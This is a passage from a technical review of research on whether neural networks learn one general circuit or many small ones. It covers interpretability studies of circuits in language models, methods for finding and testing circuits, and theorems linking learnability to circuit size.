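Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses part of its adder too. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

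Goodfire attributes reuse to the limited number of parameters available during training. Another explanation, the low-hanging fruit account, is that once a model can add numbers, learning to convert months into numbers immediately lowers the loss, while a separate adder for months would have to form from scratch. Sharing also fixes fewer parameters, so we can't tell from the shared adder whether parameter volume or the path of training led to the reuse.

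*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) describes addition in three mid-sized models as a single "Clock" algorithm that manipulates numbers arranged along a helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of a larger collection of rules. The two descriptions partly overlap, because a neuron that fires for even numbers fits both a simple rule and a wave with a period of 2. Calling the process one algorithm does not settle whether each of its separate waves lowers the loss, as each does in small networks.

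A model with one adder may fail to use it on some problems that need it. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for digits and 36.4 per cent for English words. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of units that mattered most in each format. The two sets had 14.5 per cent of their combined units in common, so about a quarter of each set was shared, compared with about 1 per cent for two random sets.

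Models that used more of the same units for digits and English words were more accurate on the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. Models were also more likely to answer a given problem in words correctly when it engaged the circuit for digits. de Varda and colleagues say they have no theory to explain this, and they did not identify what the shared units compute. Still, a model can apparently have a good circuit for a task and fail because the input does not engage it.

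*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examined how six language models choose between singular and plural verbs. In each model, a single direction in the network's internal activity controlled the choice. Removing that direction made agreement worse, and reversing it made the model prefer singular verbs where it should have used plural ones, and vice versa. Many circuits could still contribute to the same direction, so the result doesn't show that each model uses only one circuit for agreement.

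### Longer training and larger models

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether training gradually merges partial rules into a general procedure, which should make later versions of a model rely less on those rules. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that the final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that remained in the final version accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution to performance. Deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, which suggests that any competing mechanism contributed little. The study starts at the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, so it cannot rule out an earlier change of mechanism.

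In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how consistently OLMo-2-1B used the same components for different examples of a task as it trained. Consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens (pieces of text) and then declined. If a general mechanism had gradually taken over, consistency should have risen. But the model's accuracy was close to chance for much of training, so the change may be weak evidence of how it eventually solved the tasks.

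Longer training can add redundant circuits instead of merging them. In small networks trained on modular addition, Schiffman found that training ten times longer with weight decay increased the number of frequencies towards the maximum, while turning weight decay off after grokking kept it low. Schiffman's explanation assumes that a circuit's squared norm grows with the square of its strength, so dividing the work equally among eight circuits cuts the weight-decay penalty to an eighth. This is the case κ = 1 in the formula from the theory of circuit efficiency. For networks with three or more layers, the same formula predicts that dividing the work increases the penalty.

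There is some evidence that larger models share more features across languages. Anthropic's researchers gave models the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and counted how many features were active in more than one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, and most of the sharing was in its middle layers. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison doesn't show whether separate circuits merged or the larger model learned shared ones from the start.

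Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, propose that language models learn general solutions because different examples produce shared gradients. This resembles Pope's earlier argument that training strengthens a circuit more often if it helps with more examples. If gradients from several tasks strengthened the same circuit while it was still forming, the tasks could come to share it without separate circuits merging.

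### More circuits than neurons

Limited room encourages sharing, but a network can hold more circuits than its number of neurons suggests. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack many small networks into a large one, provided that only a few are active at once. The number that fit grows roughly in proportion to the large network's parameter count. Suppose each small network has 10 neurons per layer and reads from 10 channels, while the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and 1,000 channels. If each small network needed its own neurons, only 100 would fit. But the large network has 10,000 times as many weights per layer as a small one, so the construction could fit up to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

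The small networks have to share channels and neurons. Each one represents its values along its own set of random directions in the channels. In a wide network, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so an active small network interferes only weakly with the others. Each neuron of a small network also has many copies spread across the large network, and every copy serves several small networks. If another active small network disturbs a few of the copies, averaging over all of them still gives approximately the right value. When too many small networks are active at once, the interference overwhelms the signal. The post's authors later found errors in some of the mathematics, but said these did not greatly change the conclusions.

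When circuits share every weight, as in this construction, no circuit has parameters of its own. A circuit's size then has to mean the number of independent constraints it places on combinations of weights, rather than the number of individual parameters it fixes. Each of these constraints removes a degree of freedom, so the network still cannot hold more independent circuits than it has parameters.

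*Circuits in Superposition* uses hand-built weights to show what a network can represent, but leaves open what training will produce. Its authors did not know whether real data activates circuits rarely enough to favor this arrangement. They hoped to study training by combining singular learning theory with the low-hanging fruit prior.

### Testing the circuits that researchers find

Circuit-finding methods look for small subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour, so they tend to return small subnetworks even if the behaviour depends on much of the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore devised three statistical tests for circuits that other researchers had already described:

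- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the right circuits were known in advance.

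| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Both passed | Both passed | Both passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Identifying who receives something in a sentence | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Choosing a later year to end a date range | Failed | Failed | Failed |

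The circuits that failed all three tests came from GPT-2 small, while the two that passed at least one came from even smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the date circuit, and a fifth from the circuit for identifying recipients, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the full model. But both circuits matched the full model much better than random subnetworks containing 90 per cent of its connections. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it means only that the test detected no departure from the ideal. The researchers did not measure how often the tests would miss a real departure.

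Whether a model appears to have one general circuit or many specialised ones also depends on which parts researchers count. Li and Subramani identified circuits for six tasks in five models. When they counted attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit belonged to a core that recurred in at least half the examples. But with one search method, deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than deleting another task's circuit. When they counted individual neurons, the recurring core covered just 3.9 per cent of each example's circuit, but deleting it mainly harmed its own task.

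The circuit found also depended heavily on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task found sets of components with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods, applied to different tasks, found circuits with an average overlap of 0.56.

Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated searches on similar tokens. Yet connections found with one group of tokens usually helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

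Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from many interchangeable subnetworks, so counting every different-looking circuit as a separate mechanism would overstate how many mechanisms a model has. They also trained small transformers to use two rules that relied on different components, and their tests correctly told the two apart.

### Forcing the weights to be sparse

OpenAI researchers tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how models are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand was nonzero.

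For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall training loss. One circuit determines whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark, using two neurons, one attention head and nine connections in all. Another tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. The researchers reasoned that a long list should dilute this average, and they found that the full model did make mistakes on long lists.

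These small circuits are weak evidence about which solutions ordinary training tends to find. Deleting small weights after every step rules out solutions that depend on many small weights, no matter how much parameter volume those solutions occupy or how easily gradient descent could find them. The ordinary model reached the same loss with much larger circuits, so good performance did not require the smallest ones. But counting connections can make an ordinary model look more complicated than it is, because the model may spread a simple calculation across many neurons.

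Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. They had preliminary success training sparse models to imitate the internal activity of ordinary ones. The sparse model then serves as an interpretable substitute, but researchers have to check separately that it computes its answers the same way the ordinary model does.

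### Splitting the weights without choosing a task

Parameter decomposition starts with the whole network instead of a chosen behaviour. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that represents each mechanism as a list of numbers, one for each network parameter. The lists add up to the original network's parameters. A mechanism can therefore span many neurons or share them with other mechanisms. The method used gradients to estimate which mechanisms mattered for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a replacement, partly because such estimates are often poor.

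*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's 24 main weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents and predicts which ones the model needs at each position in a text. It then checks that the output stays nearly the same when the others are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

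The final decomposition had 9,972 active subcomponents, but the model needed an average of only 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent, at each position. Some attention subcomponents spanned several heads, so a search that treats each head as a unit would split them. With only the necessary subcomponents, the model's loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the decomposition misses a good deal of what the model learned later. The decomposition performed reasonably well when the researchers searched for a damaging combination for 20 steps, but very badly when they searched for 160.

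The method avoids choosing a task, but it still favors small parts. It explicitly rewards using few subcomponents, and each subcomponent has a very simple form. Bushnaq and colleagues note that without some pressure of this kind, they could call the whole network a single component. The figure of 205 does not establish how many circuits are at work, because the subcomponents could be successive steps in one long computation or parts of many parallel ones.

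The method could leave spare circuits out of its count. If a network has two complete circuits for reading barcodes, and either one produces the same output as both together, the method can mark one as necessary and the other as removable. It would have to keep both if their outputs were added together, because removing either one would change the network's confidence in its answer.

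## Proofs that tie learning to circuit size (2024–2026)

From 2024 on, theorists proved versions of the padding argument for particular kinds of network. The theorems relate the chance of learning a function, or the size of a network's weights, to the size of the smallest network, circuit or formula that computes it. None of them covers gradient descent's path from a random start to a solution, so they are much more relevant to the size claim than to the other two.

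### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, studied guess and check on data labeled by a narrow "teacher" network. The learner, or "student", is a wider network of the same depth. Each of its parameters takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. If the teacher is narrow enough, the student that guess and check accepts will probably do well on new examples.

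Let P_T be the chance that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N = [ln(1/P_T) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

examples. The proof treats the random students as a list that exists before anyone looks at the data. Somewhere among the first 1/P_T or so students there is usually one that matches the teacher, so the search rarely goes much further. A student with an error rate above ε passes all N tests with probability below e^(−εN). On a list of 1/P_T students, about e^(−εN)/P_T bad ones should therefore slip through, and this number becomes negligible once εN is comfortably larger than ln(1/P_T).

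It remains to estimate P_T. A student matches the teacher if some of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and ignore all the surplus neurons, which can then do anything. Ignoring them takes many zeros, because each copied neuron needs a zero weight for every surplus neuron in the layer below. Some architectures give each neuron a scale factor that multiplies its total input. There, a zero scale factor and a zero bias (the constant a neuron adds to its input) are enough to switch a surplus neuron off. If d_l is the student's width at layer l and d*_l the teacher's, the number of parameters that the student must fix is

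Σ (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l) without scale factors, and Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) with them.

The next table gives the number of examples that guarantees at most 10 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence. The setup has 100 inputs, two hidden layers, a student 1,000 neurons wide, a teacher 10 neurons wide, and four possible values for each parameter.

| What the guarantee counts | Parameters | Examples needed |
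|---|---|---|
| Everything in the student | 1,103,001 | 15 million |
| What the copy fixes, without scale factors | 12,021 | 167,000 |
| What the copy fixes, with scale factors | 5,112 | 71,000 |
| The teacher alone, if the learner knew its size | 1,131 | 16,000 |

The student's spare parameters make learning harder, but by far less than a simple count of them would suggest. This benefit comes entirely from sampling parameter settings. A learner that looked for the most probable setting would gain nothing, since all settings are equally probable.

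Nobody knows of a small network that labels real photographs perfectly, so Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for the formula to give the error rate of a standard image network. They based the calculation on the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-50, which has a 25 per cent error rate, the teacher would have about 159,000 parameters and a twentieth of the usual number of channels in each layer. Such a teacher may not exist, and they warn that ordinary training might fail to find it even if it does.

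A teacher can contain several circuits side by side, and the theorem then counts both the weights within each circuit and the zero weights between circuits. Two circuits that are each 10 neurons wide make a teacher 20 neurons wide, with 400 weights between one hidden layer and the next. Only 200 of those weights carry signals within a circuit, and the other 200 have to be zero so that the circuits do not interfere. A single circuit 20 neurons wide also fixes 400 weights, so the factorised solution has the same count even though it is simpler. However, the count gives only a lower limit on volume, and real circuits may tolerate some interference.

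### A bound that survives a change in the data

The narrow-teacher theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, wanted a bound that would still hold if, say, a network trained to recognise animals in outdoor photographs then had to recognise them indoors. Singular learning theory assumes a fixed distribution, but Solomonoff induction does not, so he adapted the standard proof from programs to parameters.

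The bound compares a Bayesian learner with any fixed parameter setting w that predicts well. Let V be the total volume of the prior. Let V_ε(w) be the volume of all settings whose log probabilities stay within ε of those of w on every possible input. Over n examples, with losses in bits,

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w + nε + log₂(V / V_ε(w)).

The proof starts from a Bayesian learner's total loss, which is −log₂ of the average probability that settings drawn from the prior give to the observed labels. Settings close to w make up a fraction V_ε(w)/V of the prior, and each gives those labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w does. Leaving out the other settings' contributions can only lower the average, so taking the logarithm gives the bound. The proof holds wherever the inputs came from.

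If the settings close to w fill one part in 2^20 of the prior, the learner's total loss is at most 20 bits higher than if it had known w in advance, however many examples it sees. The bound limits only the total, so after 1,000 outdoor photographs and 100 indoor ones, all 20 extra bits could have come from the indoor ones. It also requires the learner to keep updating as new labels arrive, so it doesn't cover a network that stops learning before the switch to indoor photographs, and people usually deploy networks with learning stopped.

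The copying argument from the narrow-teacher theorem can give a figure for V_ε(w), which Bushnaq does not calculate for any real network. In the example above, 5,112 parameters with four possible values each take 10,224 bits, and a copy matches the teacher exactly, so ε can be zero. A Bayesian learner that always predicts the likelier label loses at least one bit with each mistake, so it would make at most 10,224 mistakes in total, even if an opponent chose the inputs. This learner averages over every network that fits, whereas guess and check uses only one.

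V_ε(w) is smaller than the volume the learning coefficient describes, because it requires agreement on every possible input, while the other volume depends only on average loss. Bushnaq asks whether V_ε(w) shrinks in a similarly regular way as ε falls, and whether researchers could estimate it by sampling around a trained network. He also asks whether a network's prior resembles a prior over programs with limited time and memory. He expects it does not for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network is loose enough to include a family of polynomials. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a computer with such limits, but he has not been able to prove the resemblance even for them.

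The best reference setting w can change with the amount of data, and so can the number of circuits it contains. Suppose one small circuit takes 20 bits to specify and leaves a loss of 0.5 bits per example, and adding a second takes another 20 bits and reduces the loss to 0.3. The one-circuit reference then gives the tighter bound below 100 examples, and the two-circuit reference does above 100. A larger single circuit that reached 0.3 with only 30 bits would beat the pair at any n. The volume V_ε(w) includes every way of building the same function, so for a given function the bound does not depend on whether w uses one circuit or several.

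### The same targets at every width

The narrow-teacher guarantee weakens as the student gets wider. Even with scale factors, each surplus neuron has two parameters that must be fixed, so an infinitely wide student would need infinitely many examples. Hänni's rough calculation similarly suggested that a very wide Bayesian network learns only a weighted sum of parities. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the outcome depends on how the weights are scaled as the network grows.

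A network computes its output by adding up contributions from the N neurons in its last hidden layer, then dividing the sum by √N under standard scaling or by N under mean-field scaling. With 10,000 neurons and random weights, the output is typically about 1 under standard scaling and about 0.01 under mean-field scaling. To move the output by 1, each neuron's contribution has to shift by about 0.01 under standard scaling and about 1 under mean-field scaling.

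In the limit of infinite width, the hidden layers of a standard network therefore keep their random responses, and learning only changes how the network combines them. The network becomes a fixed kernel method, which measures the similarity of two inputs by a rule that does not depend on the labels. Such a rule cannot favor the right parity in advance. If it treats 64 input bits alike, for example, it gives equal weight to each of the 1.8 × 10^18 parities of 32 of them. Earlier theorems show that kernel methods need more than a polynomial number of examples to learn parities. Under mean-field scaling, fitting the data changes what a typical hidden neuron responds to, so the network can build intermediate results.

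Vaintrob and Hänni measure a target's complexity by a negative log probability per neuron, and they call its limit as the network widens the reduced entropy, s. If s is 5, a network 1,000 neurons wide comes close to the target with probability of about e^(−5,000), and one 2,000 neurons wide with probability of about e^(−10,000). Their main theorem fixes the depth and considers a family of targets on d input bits. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of d. Four statements are then equivalent:

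- An infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the targets from a polynomial number of examples.
- A Bayesian network of some polynomial width does the same.
- A network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets with an error that tends to zero.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial.

The third statement requires only that a reasonably small network for the task exists. If one does, an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn the task from a reasonable amount of data. This includes parity, which gradient descent fails to learn. The Bayesian network has a fixed depth, while the parity circuit that pairs up 1,000 bits needs ten layers. However, Vaintrob mentions in the comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* that Hänni has a construction of depth two.

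#### Cloning and compression

The proof shows that a small network implies low reduced entropy by building a wide network that contains many copies of each of the small network's neurons. Suppose the small network has W neurons per layer and the wide one has N. Each layer of the wide network is divided into W groups, and every neuron in a group copies the same neuron in the small network. Neurons in one group send nearly identical signals, so only the average of the weights from each group matters. If W is 100 and N is a million, a hidden neuron has a million incoming weights, but copying the small network fixes only 100 averages of them. That number doesn't depend on N, so the entropy per neuron stays the same however wide the network becomes.

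The converse is harder to prove, because a wide network could spread what it has learned thinly over a huge number of neurons. The proof splits each layer's responses into independent directions whose strengths add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can have a strength of 0.01 or more. A polynomial number of randomly chosen neurons is enough to preserve the strong directions. In the weak directions, the construction replaces what the neurons learned with fresh random noise, and Vaintrob and Hänni show that this barely changes the output on any of the 2^d inputs.

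Compression also keeps the number of examples from growing with width. The guess-and-check formula depends on ln(1/P), which here is about sN and grows without bound with N. But a typical wide network that fits the data agrees almost everywhere with some network of polynomial size, and there are few enough of these small networks that a polynomial number of examples can rule out the inaccurate ones.

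A further condition is that the learner gives each network a probability proportional to its prior times e^(−Nβ × training loss), where β does not grow with width. The factor of N makes the data count for more in wider networks, where the prior would otherwise overwhelm any fixed set of examples.

The last step assumes that a wide network learns from n examples. Some network with about n neurons can memorise those examples, and cloning it shows that settings with low training loss are not too rare in the prior. The learner therefore never has to move very far from its prior. Since it ends up with mostly accurate networks, accurate networks cannot be too rare in the prior either, and the reduced entropy must be polynomial.

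#### How far the theorem reaches

The exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers, so the theorem is practically useful only for networks with two or three layers. If a bound grew as d^(2L), for instance, inputs of 40 bits would give about four billion for three layers and 10^32 for ten. Vaintrob expects that an extra limit on how much each layer can magnify small errors would remove this dependence on depth, but the proof is unfinished.

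It also requires neurons with bounded outputs, which excludes ordinary ReLU neurons but would allow a ReLU with a ceiling. The inputs must be uniformly random bit strings, unlike photographs or text. It covers only Bayesian learning, and finite widths larger than any polynomial need an additional assumption.

A network of polynomial width is roughly a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, so one could read the theorem as "learnable exactly when a small circuit exists". Vaintrob and Hänni avoid stating it that way because their constructions do not preserve depth, which computer scientists use to distinguish many classes of circuit.

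The theorem is also too coarse to distinguish one circuit from several. A single circuit of d² gates and a collection of d such circuits are both polynomial in size, although the collection is d times larger. Inspecting a wide Bayesian network would not easily show which it had learned. If the network resembled the cloned network in the proof, every neuron would have many copies, and deleting a few copies would do little harm even if there were only one circuit.

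### Circuits that regularise one another

The theorem concerns a network that learns one target, whereas a language model learns many things at once. Vaintrob conjectures that circuits for different tasks regularise one another when they are in the same network. They share one total weight norm, so each gets less than it could use alone. If 100 circuits share a fixed squared norm equally, each has 1 per cent of it, and so a tenth of the norm. This would act on each circuit like much stronger weight decay.

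Strong regularisation also distinguishes mean-field scaling from standard scaling. If the conjecture is right, a wide network under standard scaling could behave like a fixed kernel when it learns a single small task, but build proper circuits when it learns that task along with many others. Each circuit would then behave as if it were alone in a mean-field network, and one could describe it by its own infinite-width limit.

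The conjecture is still loose, because Vaintrob deliberately leaves open what counts as a shared resource and his worked example, a network that removes noise from sparse signals, relies partly on unpublished analysis. He expects exceptions in narrower networks, where a circuit may depend on a few specialised neurons with no copies. Experimenters could look for the effect by training a wide network on one task, adding unrelated tasks, and checking whether the hidden neurons' responses to the first task become less random.

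Even then, mutual regularisation would describe how circuits affect one another when a network has to learn several tasks, but it would not explain why a network uses several circuits for a single task.

### Circuit size as a penalty on weights

Bayesian learning favours small circuits indirectly, through parameter volume. A learner could also search directly for the smallest circuit that fits the data, but this is hard because circuits are discrete. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2026) argues that the search becomes easier for functions with continuous outputs, and that it may be solved approximately by residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output.

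A Boolean circuit can only approximate a continuous function, and greater accuracy takes more gates. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates needed to approximate f with error ε. If this grows as ε^(−γ) with γ = 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates. Jacot defines a function's norm by

‖f‖^γ = the maximum over ε of ε^γ × C(f, ε),

and proves that when γ is greater than 2,

‖f₁ + … + f_m‖ ≤ c × (‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_m‖),

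where c depends on γ but not on m. The average of a million functions, each with norm 1, therefore has a norm of at most c. A circuit for the average does not have to compute all million. It can compute a random sample, using rough versions of many functions and accurate corrections for a few. Random sampling by itself takes on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, so when each function already costs more than that, the averaging adds only a constant factor. From the slow rate at which language models improve with more data, Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language.

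This is perhaps the most useful part of the paper for the question of whether gradient descent learns one circuit or several. A network that averages many weak circuits has a far higher gate count than any one of them, but its norm may be hardly larger, provided that each circuit would also need a large norm to be highly accurate.

#### From weights to gates and back

The other half of the argument measures the complexity of a ResNet's parameters. A simplified version is

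R = Σ |θ_i| × (the typical size of ∂f/∂θ_i),

which weights each parameter by how strongly it affects the output. If one deletes connections at random, sparing the important ones and strengthening the survivors to compensate, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. Jacot needs a more complicated measure for the rigorous proof, but the idea is the same. The surviving connections can then be turned into a circuit of about that size, apart from logarithmic factors.

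To turn a circuit into a ResNet, the proof represents true as 1 and false as −1. AND becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR becomes the maximum, and NOT becomes a change of sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these. Minimum and maximum pass on one of their inputs unchanged, so small errors do not grow through the layers. Since the circuit works only on a grid of inputs, the network interpolates between grid points.

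Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so 1,000 gates could become up to a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Minimising the ResNet measure therefore guarantees a circuit with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates. Jacot suggests that the worst case may arise only for circuits whose intermediate values are very irregular. For chains of smooth functions, the bound is much closer to optimal. The theorem also requires the function to be fairly smooth, which rules out sudden jumps.

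#### Wide layers and long chains

The step from circuits to ResNets does not use the plain gate count. For a circuit with n_ℓ gates in layer ℓ, it uses

|C|_(2/3) = (Σ n_ℓ^(2/3))^(3/2),

with the gates arranged in whatever layers make this smallest. The next table gives the value for some fixed arrangements of 1,000 gates.

| Arrangement | Value |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 |
| Two equal layers | 1,414 |
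| Ten equal layers | 3,162 |
| One layer of 991 gates and nine layers of one gate | 1,129 |

With L equal layers, the value is √L times the number of gates, |C|. The paper gives a smaller upper limit, L^(1/3) × |C|, which appears to be an error. For 1,000 gates, that limit would be 1,260 with two layers and 2,154 with ten. The sum inside the brackets is at most L^(1/3) × |C|^(2/3), and raising that to the power 3/2 gives √L × |C|. The main theorem uses the measure itself, so the correction does not affect it.

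The measure favours shallow, parallel computation. Two 500-gate circuits that run side by side in ten equal layers have a value of 3,162. If one must run after the other, the gates fill 20 layers and the value rises to 4,472. A single 1,000-gate circuit that fills the same ten layers also has a value of 3,162, because the measure depends only on the number of gates in each layer, not on whether they belong to one circuit or several. Jacot suspects that the exponent 2/3 is an artefact of the proof, so a better theorem may not favour parallel circuits.

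Elsewhere in the paper, Jacot comes closer to the factorisation claim. Minimising the norm is roughly equivalent to writing the target as a weighted sum of basic circuits and penalising the total size of the weights. A greedy method could add one basic circuit at a time. Jacot suggests that if the target is a sum of many simple circuits, the number of steps might be exponential only in the size of the largest one. This is very close to Vaintrob and Rimsky's low-hanging fruit argument, but it comes from a theory of circuit size instead of a picture of the loss.

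Jacot leaves the analysis of such a method to later work. The method would also differ from ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time and does not add whole circuits. Ordinary weight decay does not penalise the ResNet measure either, because it adds up squared weights regardless of their effect on the output. Researchers aim to prove that gradient descent minimises some measure of this kind, but they have not yet done so.

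### When the network prefers short formulas

The Oxford experiments of 2018 to 2021 left open which kind of simplicity parameter volume tracks. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) answers this for simplified networks with discrete weights. These networks correspond one to one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of input patterns joined by ORs. A random network's chance of computing a function falls exponentially with the length of the function's shortest DNF. That length also determines the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute the function.

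A function with a small circuit can still need a long DNF. Parity, for example, has a tiny circuit but the longest DNF of any function. According to Mingard, these networks cannot learn functions with long DNFs, so they cannot learn parity. Yet the Bayesian networks in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, which can also be shallow, learn parity easily. Their neurons can add up their inputs, whereas a DNF is a list of patterns and cannot count. A prior over "small circuits" therefore depends on what each neuron can compute.

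DNF networks also show what happens to a collection of small circuits when parameter volume and weight norm favour the same solutions. Each pattern in the list works separately, much like the lookups of a network that has memorised its data. Mingard found that weight decay strengthens the bias towards short formulas and significantly improves generalisation. Suppose a network has learned the patterns "A and B" and "A and not B". Together they cover exactly the inputs where A is true, so the single pattern "A" could replace them. The network can reach it by dropping B from the first pattern and then deleting the second, and its output stays correct after each change. At least in this toy case, two small circuits can merge without crossing a barrier, as Pope had proposed for grokking.

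The thesis also makes it harder to combine these theorems with the evidence on how training samples functions. Mingard finds that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when the networks start to learn features, that is, when their hidden layers adapt to the task. Vaintrob and Hänni's circuit prior depends on that adaptation. An infinitely wide network under standard scaling has no such prior, because its hidden layers stay nearly fixed. The claim about circuit size may therefore hold best in networks that learn features, where the claim about sampling is weakest.
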